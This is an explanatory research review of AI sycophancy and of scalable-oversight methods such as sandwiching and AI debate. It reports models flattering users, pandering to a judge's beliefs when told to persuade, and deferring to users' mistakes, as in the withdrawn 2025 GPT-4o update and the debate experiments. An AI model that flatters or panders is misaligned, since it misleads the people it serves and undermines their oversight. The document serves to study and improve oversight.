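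The most direct finding on detection is weaker than it sounds. Stanford University's (2026) announcement of the research said that participants reported both the approving and the critical AI to be objective "at the same rate", which suggested that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes how such a comparison was made. Participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI, and GPT-4o labeled whether they had called it objective, fair or unbiased. They did so in 7% of the reflections on the approving AI and 8% of those on the critical one, which was not a statistically significant difference.

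These are counts of spontaneous remarks, and more than nine in ten participants made none. The preprint calls the analysis limited and exploratory, since people may have thought the AI was objective without writing it down. The *Science* paper did collect ratings of objectivity in one experiment, but its main text uses them for a different purpose, to show that people who considered the adviser more objective were swayed more by its approval.

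Higher trust doesn't prove that people failed to notice the sycophancy either. Each participant used only one kind of AI, so nobody could compare the two, and some may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it. The paper's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, said in Stanford's announcement that users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centered and morally dogmatic. People may also have trusted the other AI less because it criticized them, which would explain part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues compared the approving AI with a disapproving one and had no neutral condition. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

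Being suspicious of AI in general did little to protect people from flattery. In one experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but its approval swayed them just as much.

### The GPT-4o update

The same preference for agreeable answers misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release.

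OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- **Offline tests**, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- **User trials** gave the update to a small number of people. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage suggested that they liked it.
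- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, were less happy. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". After the full release, two days of feedback and monitoring showed that something was wrong.

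The trial measured what users liked, so it couldn't show whether they had noticed the flattery. Someone can see that a compliment is excessive and still press thumbs-up, and Cheng and colleagues' participants also gave better ratings to the AI that approved of them. The testers, by contrast, were comparing the model's behavior with OpenAI's written principles and had no personal problem that it could be supportive about.

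The episode is evidence that experienced people can sense sycophancy before they can name it, but it doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI didn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had doubted earlier updates that turned out to be fine. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics look good.

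### Recognizing visible flattery

If people can sense sycophancy, developers may only need to ask them to look for it. One participant in an online discussion of activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations, argued that human feedback fails to discourage bad answers mainly when raters can't recognize them as bad. The participant thought ordinary people could surely recognize a model that crudely repeats a user's opinions. Developers could tell raters to watch for this, show them a few examples and train the model on conversations where it is likely to happen. The participant expected this to eliminate most crude sycophancy, but accepted that subtle cases might survive.

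*The Social Sycophancy Scale* supports the claim about crude sycophancy. In two studies, 586 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. The chatbot had instructions either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge the user's views. Readers rated it from 1 to 5 on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". On the eight statements in the final scale, the sycophantic chatbots averaged 4.09 in the first study, and the challenging ones averaged 2.70. In the second study, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92.

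If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time in the first study and 87% in the second. But the instructions pushed the chatbots towards opposite extremes, and the statements drew readers' attention to flattery. The readers were also outsiders, so any flattery was aimed at someone else.

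Readers' trust in the chatbot was related differently to each of the scale's three parts. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

| Part of the scale | What readers rated | Correlation with trust, first study | Correlation with trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness | Flattery and eagerness to please | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions | −0.01 | 0.02 |
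| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Readers who saw more flattery trusted the chatbot less, but those who saw more agreement trusted it about the same. They could easily see that it agreed, but not whether the agreement was genuine. A chatbot that agreed with a user who was right would also score highly on the measure of uncritical agreement.

Outside the laboratory, some users look for sycophancy on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit community devoted to ChatGPT. Many users recognized sycophancy by stock phrases such as "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others tested ChatGPT on things they already knew. One startup founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas and reported that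 ChatGPT supported them all. Users also compared its answers with those of other models, search engines and books, pretended to be someone else, or noticed that it changed its position when they framed a question differently.

These posts show what people do, but not how often they are right. Users who never noticed any sycophancy had no reason to write about it, and Noshin and colleagues didn't check the complaints against the models' behavior. Some complaints may be mistaken, because a model can contradict itself through random variation in its answers rather than sycophancy. One user remembered GPT-4o's April release as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, they were either praising the release that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy or confusing it with another version.

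### Agreement without the flattery

The proposal to instruct raters assumes that they will recognize sycophancy once they know what to look for. That is plausible for praise, which is visible in the text, but not for agreement on a question whose answer they can't check.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had much of the help the proposal recommends. They knew their job was to find wrong answers, they had practiced on examples, and they earned more for being right. They still accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers about the passages, because they lacked the time or knowledge to check them. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment had the same difficulty with a chatbot that really was pandering to them.

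Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's agreement influences people more than its tone does. In one experiment, they presented the same verdicts either in the warm, casual tone of a close friend or in a neutral, machine-like tone. The tone made no significant difference to how much the approval swayed people. Warmth isn't quite the same as flattery, but the result suggests that a model could keep its influence without sounding friendly.

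A direct test would vary the flattery independently of the raters' ability to check the answer, and would have the model respond to the raters' own opinions. None of these experiments did all of that. Together, they still support the forum participant's claim about crude sycophancy, but they give little reason to extend it to questions that raters can't check.

Following the participant's advice could make the remaining sycophancy harder to notice. In the studies behind the Social Sycophancy Scale, flattery and uncritical agreement were correlated (0.61 and 0.49), so a reader who noticed the flattery had some warning about the agreement. If raters penalized only what they could see, training might remove the flattery but leave the agreement. Users would then lose the warning and might trust the model more. Nobody in these studies trained a model this way, so the size of the risk is unknown.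 It would be smaller if raters could also recognize and penalize unwarranted agreement.

Some of the Reddit users' habits would still work on a model that had stopped flattering. The startup founder's test with bad ideas can expose a general tendency to agree, but it can't show whether ChatGPT's verdict on a promising idea is sincere. Comparing answers from several models can help if they don't all make the same mistake or pander in the same way. Pretending to be someone else takes the least expertise, because the user only has to notice whether the answer changes and doesn't need to know which answer is right.

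## What do sandwiching experiments show about non-experts supervising a model?

Reddit users who try such tricks rarely learn whether they worked, because they don't know which of ChatGPT's answers were right. In *sandwiching* experiments, researchers can find out, because non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer. The researchers then score the non-experts against the experts.

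### The design

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the essay about the eight-year-old heir, proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name describes the model's position between non-experts who are less capable than it is at some task and experts who are more capable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model has the knowledge to do well but doesn't do reliably when simply asked.
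2. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model, using the oversight method under test. They can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written.
3. Once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, the experts judge the result against that of a model they supervised themselves.
4. The researchers revise the method and start again.

The aim is to find a method that works the first time, before any expert has checked it, because no expert will be able to check a model that outperforms them all. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to people who want software but cannot fully specify it or check the result.

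A simple score for a method is the share of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts that it closes:

share closed = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF.

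One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects such as law and sociology. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read a story, so the "experts" on this task were people with enough time to read it.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
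| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the model closed 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the reading task. People working with the model also did better than the model alone, so they were contributing to the results.

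These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading task). The design requires non-experts who know less than the model, but excluding the strongest participants also made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Unlike real overseers, participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which techniques worked.

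The model's help also made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. When the four participants' combined answer had the highest confidence the scoring allowed, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

### Supervising the model or filling its gaps

Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model, either by asking for individual facts before showing it the whole question or by asking about each option separately and clearing the conversation in between. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias* (2025), obtained the transcripts and found that participants did worse on the exam questions when their conversations were longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The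 conference version of the paper (2026) adds that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 60% right regardless of what the person knows. Together they get 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 right. That is 16 more than the model alone, although the person has not evaluated anything the model wrote. In general,

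gain over the model = share of answers the person knows × model's error rate

If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person adds only 2 points. The gain shrinks further if the person can't answer most of the questions the model gets wrong.

The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Hard questions probably caused both longer conversations and more mistakes, so cross-examination may still have helped. The explanation also doesn't work for the reading task, where participants couldn't have known the answers and the length of the conversation made no difference. In that task, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real. This is better evidence of supervision, but the method requires a reliable text to check the model against.

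Other data show that a person and an AI can do well together overall even when the person doesn't catch the AI's mistakes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment with three decision tasks in which people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The advice raised people's accuracy by 6 to 25 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but lowered it on all 23 questions the AI got wrong.

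An overseer could focus on cases where the model is unsure. In a rating task studied in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were more accurate than the model when its confidence was low and less accurate when it was high. Dividing the work this way uses people's knowledge well but leaves the model's confident mistakes unchecked.

### When people have little knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues tested how chatting with a model affects the judgments of people who know almost nothing about the subject. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, chatted with GPT-3.5, then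 revised their estimates. They couldn't search the internet, but they received instructions in the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by copying its answers.

Each participant faced one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, which gave 192 chances to correct a mistake. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these cases. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the chat, although it had given a wrong one when the researchers asked it. Another 12 had other explanations, such as guesses or slips. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the chances, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. However, an overall accuracy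 of 71% means that participants got roughly 100 of the 576 other questions wrong, even though GPT-3.5 had answered them correctly, so they lost more right answers by doubting it than they gained.

Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each option, similar to a very short debate. Reading the arguments made them follow GPT-3.5 less. The odds they gave its answer typically rose by a factor of 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also more accurate on questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall, they scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements during the chat did not differ significantly. Greater skepticism helps most when the model is often wrong, and GPT-3.5 was right three times out of four.

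The researchers also tested whether people's questioning techniques could improve the model's performance. They showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to imitate the strategy on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. The best participant's conversations raised this to 84.9%, less than the 10-point improvement required for a bonus. That participant's long exchanges may have helped mainly by giving GPT-3.5 more steps to correct itself.

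### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants had spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, perhaps too little to catch a mistake. Recchia and colleagues therefore paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave their probabilities, read GPT-4's answer and gave their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave their final probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

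Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of 10 people did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with web search | 73% |
| People with web search and GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with web search, GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% |

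Neither form of help from GPT-4 made people noticeably more accurate. Two of the 10 people who worked without it scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%.

Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's 12 wrong answers rose further while they were researching them, even though the research should have exposed some of the errors. This happened in both groups, and even among later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues show the increase in a graph but don't state its size. They report that across all 48 questions, research roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer. Over the whole procedure, the odds that people gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. People could therefore partly distinguish GPT-4's right answers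 from its wrong ones, but on average they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

Becoming more confident in a wrong answer isn't always irrational. Suppose a search turns up contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Someone who finds none should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Most people checking a wrong answer will be in this position. But the others should multiply their odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and this larger change outweighs the first. On the logarithmic scale that Recchia and colleagues used, the average change for wrong answers is

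0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.25 ≈ −0.31

On average, people who weigh informative evidence correctly lose confidence in wrong answers. Participants instead grew more confident in them, which suggests that they were too reassured by finding nothing wrong or too ready to dismiss what they found. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But with only 12 wrong answers, the increase could also have come from a few questions on which online sources happened to favor the wrong option.

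Participants' explanations support the first interpretation. Several became more confident because their research had not contradicted GPT-4. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions for the 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

### Sandwiching with models

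Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a weak model in place of the non-experts. They also need a stronger but imperfect model for it to supervise, and reliable answers to score both models against. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five data sets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. They contain long solutions or arguments, some correct and some flawed, and most of the sets include experts' notes on the flaws.

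The notes let researchers check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. Finding the right reason is often harder than reaching the right verdict. In one test, the judge read arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best of eight models from 2024 and 2025 identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human experts matched the reference explanation in 26%.

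On several tasks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B performed worst and at least one other model scored between it and the best model, so Llama could serve as the non-expert. Humans are less dependable in the expert role. On the medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician, scored against notes based on several clinicians' views, identified it in 34%. As models overtake individual experts, researchers need panels of experts or questions whose answers they can establish another way.

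### A direct test for pandering

These experiments mainly measure whether people catch wrong answers. In the one with online research, GPT-4 couldn't tailor its answers to what a participant believed, because everyone got the same answers.

Participants who chatted with a model could reveal their opinions to it. Bowman and colleagues noticed that their model was "overly deferential at times, going along with participant misunderstandings", but didn't measure how often. Some of their participants also recommended asking questions that assume a fact they had already confirmed, such as why a character was not at a party instead of whether he was there. If the assumption is wrong, such a question can lead a deferential model to invent reasons for it.

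A sandwiching experiment could test for pandering directly:

1. The non-expert answers a question and states how confident they are.
2. The model answers the same question. In a randomly chosen half of cases, it also sees the non-expert's view.
3. The non-expert reads the model's answer without knowing which half the case belongs to. They give a final answer and estimate how likely it is that the model saw their view.
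4. Researchers score the final answers against those of experts.

If the model agrees with non-experts more often when it is shown their views, the difference measures the effect of stating a view. Comparing the final answers in the two halves shows whether this effect makes people less accurate, and their estimates in step 3 show whether they can detect it.

A model could legitimately move somewhat towards a non-expert's view, because that view is evidence. But in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants' initial answers were right only 55% of the time. Suppose a model is 75% sure of one of two options (odds of 3 to 1) and such a participant favors the other. If their errors are independent, the model's odds should fall to 3 × 0.45/0.55 ≈ 2.5, or a probability of 71%. A shift much larger than these four percentage points would be pandering.

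Pandering would also undermine the strategy of relying on the model when unsure. Suppose the person's own guesses are right 55% of the time and the model repeats them on 30% of questions. The model's accuracy would fall from 75% to 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 69%, but the person would see it agree more often and might trust it more.

Bo and colleagues' experiment with machine-learning students comes close to this test. Students did poorly when using the highly sycophantic chatbot, and most said they hadn't noticed signs of sycophancy. The chatbot was following instructions to pander, so the experiment shows how pandering affects novices, not how much an ordinary model panders when they reveal their opinions.

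Testing an ordinary model would require only a small change to Recchia and colleagues' experiment with online research. They already recorded each person's view before showing GPT-4's answer, so they would need to add that view to the prompt in half of cases and generate a new answer. A single written answer also suits this test better than a chat, because participants in a chat might reveal their views in cases where the prompt is supposed to leave them out.

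## Does hearing two models argue help a weaker judge who starts out wrong?

Participants in the sandwiching experiments dealt with one model at a time, so if it told them what they wanted to hear, no second model challenged it. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers, and each tries to persuade an overseer, called the *judge*. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do.

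Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. In most experiments the researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. In *open* consultancy the model chooses the answer itself, as an ordinary chatbot does.

### Why an opponent might expose pandering

In open consultancy, a model seeking the judge's approval can argue for whatever the judge already believes. In a debate, the opposing model can win by showing that this belief is false. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which is the central premise of debate.

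If the judge is biased, refuting a lie has to be easier by a wide enough margin. Suppose that, with no opponent, a judge would accept a welcome falsehood 80% of the time and an unwelcome truth 60% of the time. A model that wants to be believed does better with the falsehood. Now add an opponent who manages to refute the falsehood half the time and to discredit the truth a tenth of the time:

falsehood: 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40

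truth: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54

The model now does better by telling the truth. But if the opponent refutes the falsehood only 30% of the time, the falsehood succeeds 56% of the time and remains the better choice, even though it is three times as easy to refute as the truth.

### Debates about a hidden text

In the first experiments, in 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. In that setting, debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters. Human judges were up to 88% accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics,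 coding and logic. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from quotation, since a debater who quotes the story gives the judge evidence the judge couldn't otherwise get. But a judge's lack of evidence is a different problem from pandering. A judge who hasn't read the story has little reason to favor either answer, so the debaters have no strong opinion to pander to. Later experiments used judges who already held a view.

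### Debaters who know what the judge believes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether debaters would pander if they could. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for their positions on 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently even after rewording. They then told each model to persuade a judge, whom they described as having a character that conflicted with the model's own position, and let the model choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

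The models tended to choose the side that the judge's character favored. When the researchers described no character, the models rarely switched from their own positions, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Facing an opponent didn't reliably reduce the switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

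The researchers told the models to win, so the experiment shows that they can pander strategically, not that they do so when someone simply asks for an answer. A model's choice of side also matters less in a debate, because the researchers assigned the opposite side to its opponent and the judge heard both. In consultancy, the judge would have heard only the side that the model expected the judge to welcome.

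The experiment can't show whether pandering worked, because the judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to stay objective and never adopted the persona described to the debaters. Models persuaded Haiku more often when they defended their own positions, which Carro and colleagues interpret as support for the premise that lying is harder. But Haiku may have shared those positions. When different models debated the same question simultaneously, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that model judges score arguments higher when they match the judges' trained beliefs, even when told to assess only the rhetoric.

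Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o judge debates about COVID-19 while playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about the pandemic. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew whom it was playing and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing this didn't help the wrong side win.

That is encouraging, but the test was mild. The researchers assigned the sides, so both debaters could tailor their arguments but not their answers. GPT-4o was also less accurate, at 69.8%, when it wasn't playing a character, so any false beliefs that came with the characters can't have reduced its accuracy much.

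### People who start out wrong

Rahman and colleagues' main experiment used 34 human judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then decided again. The 121 claims were statements like homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The models could cite scientific sources.

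Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among skeptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Before the debates, skeptics misjudged 38% of the claims, only slightly more than the 36% misjudged by people with mainstream beliefs. To see what happened to judges who started out wrong, we therefore have to group people by their first answer to each claim rather than by whether they were skeptics.

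A newer study allows the same comparison on less familiar subjects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analyzed 507 people's judgments across five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed will probably also think the United States only researched them in the 1970s, when it actually banned their flights. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one.

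Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table shows how often judges changed their answers in each direction, calculated from both papers' figures.

| | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
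|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 claims** (Rahman and colleagues) | | |
| Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 46% | 31% |
| Consultant argued for the judge's first answer | 19% | 10% |
| Consultant argued against it | 75% | 51% |
| **Science and technology** (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | | |
| Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Debate did better overall because far fewer of the judges who started out right changed their answers.

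But these consultants argued for assigned answers, so they opposed the judge about half the time. A pandering consultant would always argue for the judge's first answer. When Rahman and colleagues' consultants happened to do so, only 19% of mistaken judges changed their minds, less than half the rate in debate. Overall accuracy in these sessions rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. For someone who starts out wrong, debate therefore looks much better than a model that agrees with them. The comparison may understate the benefit of debate, because these consultants agreed with the judge by chance and were not told to please anyone.

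Having a consultant always contradict the judge would not solve the problem, because contradiction corrected 75% of mistaken judges but also misled 51% of those who were right. Wrong judges were therefore about one and a half times as likely as right ones to change their answers when a lone consultant contradicted them. In debate, they were three times as likely. Hearing a defense of their first answer apparently helped people decide when to keep it.

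Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the 2026 experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy and from 58% to 68% after debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, confidence among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after rose by 20 points in consultancy and 10 points in debate.

Debate still left many people mistaken. Each question in the 2026 experiment had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 judges the margin of error around 57.6% is about 10 points. Among the 45 who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, a large increase but not a statistically significant one. Carro and colleagues (2026) got better results by taking a majority vote among groups of three people who had read the same debate, which raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting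 people discuss the debate before answering again added nothing.

None of the debaters knew what these human judges believed. In Recchia and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrote arguments for both options without being told the non-experts' views. Carro and colleagues prepared the debates in advance without telling the models about the judge, so the models couldn't pander to the judge's belief. The results show that debate can correct some mistaken people, and that an opponent's objections can overcome an existing belief. They don't show what happens when one debater knows which mistake the judge is likely to make and builds its case around that mistake.

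### Model judges who start out wrong

Developers would like weaker models to judge debates too, so Carro and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with model judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

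These judges often knew the right answer beforehand, so the researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how accurate these misled judges were.

| Judge instructed to hold a false belief | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Two of the three model judges moved further from the truth. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with a consultant, rising from 11% to 21%. The instructions may explain part of this, since the judge was supposed to answer from its assigned point of view but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that sticks to its false belief may be following the first instruction. A person who is mistaken has no such instruction, so these models are a poor guide to human judges. But developers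 can't assume that a method that works for people will also work with model judges.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

Carro and colleagues' judges had to choose between two statements. In training, a judge more often has to decide whether a single answer is acceptable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate in this form. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

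The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles about patterns in colored grids. The main score is *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. It is stricter than accuracy for a judge that tends to approve everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 38%.

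The table compares debate with consultancy for five pairs of models. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself. The accuracy figures come from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge*.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Change in accuracy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
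|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | +7.6 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler prompt, the first gain in macro-F1 shrank to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues put the range at 7 to 16 points. Those three judges improved mostly by recognizing wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. When only the proposer argued, judges became more willing to approve its solution whether or not it was right.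 In a debate, the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures:

- **The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.** It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. That was true of every debater, including those that didn't help. In the two failures, the critic was no better at checking than the judge already was when it read the solution alone.
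- **The judge has to check what the critic says.** The judges that didn't benefit tended to treat the critic's objection as testimony to summarize. They also checked less for themselves once a critic was present, as the table shows.

With only five pairs, the experiment can't show which condition matters more, because the three successes met both conditions and the other two pairs met neither. It is also unclear how independently the successful judges reached their verdicts. In their June post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how often it reached the right verdict, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Problems that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic. A judge can write out its own check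 and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

This would also explain why a single critique worked as well as a full exchange. When the researchers showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the three successful judges reached the same verdict as with the full exchange in 94–99% of cases. The opening statement already contained the critic's verdict and its main reason. Judges that saw it became about as accurate as the critic, to within 3 points of macro-F1, so the later speeches had little to add. Developers could therefore skip the full debate when they only need a verdict. We can't tell from this experiment whether rebuttals would matter for judges who resist the critic's first objection, as a person with a firm opinion might.

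The June post adds mathematics problems, where debate helped two of three pairs. In one of those pairs, the gpt-oss judge scored a macro-F1 of 68.2% after consultancy and 74.6% after a full debate, but it did just as well (75.0%) when it read only the proposer's solution. The critic only undid the harm from hearing the proposer defend itself, which the judge could have avoided by not reading the defense.

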